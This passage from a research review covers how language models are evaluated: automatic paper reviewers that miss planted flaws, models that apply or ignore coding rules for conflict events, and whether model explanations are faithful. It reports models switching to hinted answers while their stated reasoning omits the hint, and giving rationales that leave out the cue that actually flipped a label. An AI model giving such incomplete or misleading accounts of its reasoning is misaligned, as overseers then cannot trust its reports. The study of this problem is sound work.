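In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used both kinds of edit to test programs that read a research paper and write a review of it. They started with 133 papers accepted at major AI conferences and used language models to produce two sets of altered copies.

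In 391 copies, the edit damaged the reasoning, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a result that no experiment supported. In one paper, the edit lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which no longer supported the paper's conclusion. The other 540 copies had only superficial changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, minor language errors or a table moved to the end. These neutral edits altered slightly more text on average than the damaging ones.

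Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each copy with the review of the original. They measured the number of comments on the paper's reasoning, the share of positive statements and the overall score. None of the 12 systems they list responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to neutral edits on any of the three measures.

The reviews did change, though. On average, a paper's original review and the review of a neutral copy shared only 27% to 57% of their combined distinct points, depending on the system. Someone who tested only the damaged papers would have seen very different reviews and might have concluded that the systems had detected the damage.

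Dycke and Gurevych tested whether their measures could detect a response by building an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected its response. The average gap between its responses to damaging and neutral edits was 1.70 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.13 for the real systems. This test was fairly easy to pass because the artificial reviewer never missed a flaw and only paraphrased an existing review, so its reviews probably varied less than those of a program that writes a new one each time. The measures might well have missed a response from a real system that caught one flaw in five.

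Some of the planted flaws were also debatable. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits in a sample damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on that question was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about today's much stronger ones.

### Does the model apply the codebook?

Researchers can also leave the report unchanged and edit the coding rules. He and colleagues did this with PLOVER, a scheme that classifies what one named party does to another. Its categories depend on whether an act was announced, carried out or ended. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding, so a keyword such as "hunger strike" cannot determine the label by itself.

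Fuller instructions helped most where the distinctions were finest. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over four open models.

| Instructions | Two broad categories | Four categories | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Short definitions added | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Examples and rules for hard cases added | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

A higher score doesn't prove that a model is following the rules, so He and colleagues changed the codebook in three ways.

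Reversing the order of the entries changed about a fifth of the labels but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 62.5%, or about two more correct labels out of 312. The corrections and the new errors almost cancelled out, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The next test replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1" and kept the definitions the same. The models' F1 score, weighted by category size, was 0.57 with the short definitions, 0.52 with the fullest codebook, and only 0.15 with one worked example per category and no full definitions. The models were therefore getting information from the definitions, but the extra examples and rules didn't help in this test.

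The last test gave each definition another category's name. The definition of a threat, for instance, was named "AID", so the correct label for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree was "AID". One model still answered "THREATEN". Average scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the prompt type.

He et al. warn against concluding that models go by the familiar meaning of a name and ignore its definition, because their prompts still contained the original names in other places. The instructions gave "Label: THREATEN" as a sample answer, for example, and some definitions referred to other categories by their old names. A model that answered "THREATEN" may therefore have followed one part of a contradictory prompt over another. He et al. also didn't test human coders, and a person told to call threats "aid" would probably make mistakes too.

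The test with meaningless names would be more useful for conflict reports. A researcher could run a framing test with ACLED's definitions and usual category names, then repeat it with meaningless codes in place of the names. If "unprovoked" had a smaller excess flip rate with the codes, the everyday sense of "violence against civilians" would probably be part of the reason for the flips.

### Reasons that leave out the cue

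Another way to investigate a label is to ask the model for its reasons. When an edit flipped a label for Cameroon, Muki and Owolabi ran a separate prompt on both the original and the edited report. Before giving the label, the model had to write three lines of at most 20 words each, stating who acted, what they did and why the category fits.

| Model | Flips | Rationale changed | Rationale cited the inserted phrase |
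|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18 | 94.4% | 16.7% (3) |
| Llama | 44 | 97.7% | 18.2% (8) |
| Mistral | 48 | 81.2% | 8.3% (4) |
| OLMo | 68 | 83.8% | 10.3% (7) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 11 | 36.4% | 0% (0) |

Across all five models, the rationale cited the phrase in 22 of 189 flips. Muki and Owolabi call this pattern on simple events "a definitive marker of model-induced bias". They suspect that framing triggers the flip and the model then makes up a respectable reason for it.

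The paper defines agreement between rationale and flip in two ways, which makes this hard to assess. In the main text, the rationale must cite the inserted phrase as the cause. In the appendix, the stated actor or action must change when the label does. Suppose that adding "in self-defense" to a report of soldiers shooting at protesters changes the label to "riot", and the new rationale is "Protesters attacked soldiers, who fired back". The rationale plainly reflects what the phrase implies, but it passes only the appendix's definition, because the action has changed but the phrase is not cited.

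The format also makes some edits more likely to be cited than others. A substituted actor or verb will appear in the lines about who did what, while a phrase like "according to state media" has no obvious place. Ten of Llama's flips followed edits to an actor, a verb or a negation, and these could account for all eight of its citations.

The high rates in the "rationale changed" column mean little without a comparison, because a new label needs a new justification and a model may reword its reasons after any edit. Muki and Owolabi collected rationales only for flips, so they can't show how often the reasons change when the label doesn't. They also don't report whether the labels flipped again under the new prompt. If a label didn't flip again, the rationale explains a different decision from the original one.

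### Why a missing mention doesn't prove bias

Sometimes a rationale cites no cue because no particular cue caused the label to flip. If a label was close to the boundary and "Tuesday" would have flipped it as easily as "unprovoked", a rationale that gave "unprovoked" as the reason would be wrong. The totals for Llama, Mistral and OLMo include eight flips after neutral edits. Llama's neutral flip rate in Cameroon was higher than its rate for delegitimising phrases, so general instability may explain why many of its rationales cite no cue.

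Even when a cue caused the flip, a short explanation may leave it out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish an unfaithful explanation, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer, from an incomplete one, which omits part of it. They tested three small models, including the versions of Gemma and Llama used in the conflict study. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

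Zaman and Srivastava then drew many answers to each question instead of one. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in formatting or in a metadata tag, drawing more answers made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for Gemma as a sign that its explanations were often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

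That reading is generous. If every explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a person who read only one would still miss it about seven times in eight. The conflict study collected one rationale per text, and 13% is within its range of citation rates. Those low rates are therefore compatible with models that would eventually mention the cue if asked repeatedly.

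Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can also affect the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in up to 60% for Llama. So at least some of the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than justifying it afterwards.

A model may also repeat "unprovoked" simply because the word is in the report, so a mention doesn't prove that the word affected the label. To interpret such mentions, a researcher would need to know how often they occur when the label stays the same.

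### Which words drove the fine-tuned classifier?

AfroConfliBERT can't write a rationale, so Muki and Owolabi used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the words of its input. It starts from a blank baseline, here a text made up entirely of padding tokens, and moves towards the real report in small steps. At each step it measures how much the score would respond to a slight change in each token. If *F* is the score, *x* the report and *x*′ the baseline, the share of input *i* is

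(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × the average of ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* along the path from *x*′ to *x*.

The shares add up to the difference between the score for the report and the score for the baseline. Muki and Owolabi used 50 steps and looked at the token with the largest share in each of 20 events. That token was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 12 events (60%) and a full stop or closing bracket in eight (40%). With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 36% to 81%.

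They take the verbs to confirm that the model relies on factual actions, and the punctuation as a sign that it has partly memorised the format of its training data. Neither conclusion is secure. "Killed" appears in reports of both battles and attacks on civilians, so a model that relied mainly on this verb could not tell them apart. The distinction depends on who was killed and whether they could fight back.

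Integrated gradients can also hide interactions between words. Suppose the score is *a* × *b*, where *a* is 1 if "killed" is present, *b* is 1 if "unarmed" is present, and each is 0 otherwise. When both words are present, each word's share is ½, but removing either would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The shares are calculated along a path from a blank text to the report, and don't predict the effect of a particular edit.

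The baseline may partly explain the punctuation result. A text made of padding is unlike the model's training data, and a different baseline might give a full stop a much smaller share. Deleting the punctuation and checking the label would be a more direct test. The conflict study offers limited evidence on this, because at least one of its edits that removed place names also removed a pair of brackets. Removing place names never changed AfroConfliBERT's label in 34 trials for Cameroon. The brackets may still have affected the scores, but this result doesn't suggest that the labels depend on them.

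### Do explanations predict what a model will do?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps predict the model's next answer, rather than look for a particular word in the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation.

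Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the result is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so explanations raised accuracy for all of them, by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had chosen the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

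Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that explanation.

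People seem to gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If the same happened in conflict monitoring, human reviewers who saw a model's reasons would become much more confident in its labels but only slightly better at spotting bad ones.

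The gain also depended on the edit. When the new question added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it overturned an assumption in the original, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing. Some volunteers wrote that the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the differences in gain are uncertain, but the low accuracy on overturned assumptions is a concern because changing armed victims into unarmed ones is an edit of that kind.

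The method would suit event coding well. A predictor could read the raid report, the model's label and its rationale, then guess the label for a version with unarmed victims and for a version that begins with "Unprovoked,". If the rationale is "two armed groups exchanged fire", the label should change in the first version and stay the same in the second. This checks whether the model acts on the reason it gave, even if it never mentions the cue. It is hard to guess from existing results how much the rationales would help. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations gave 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, and a report that calls a killing "unprovoked" resembles both in some ways.
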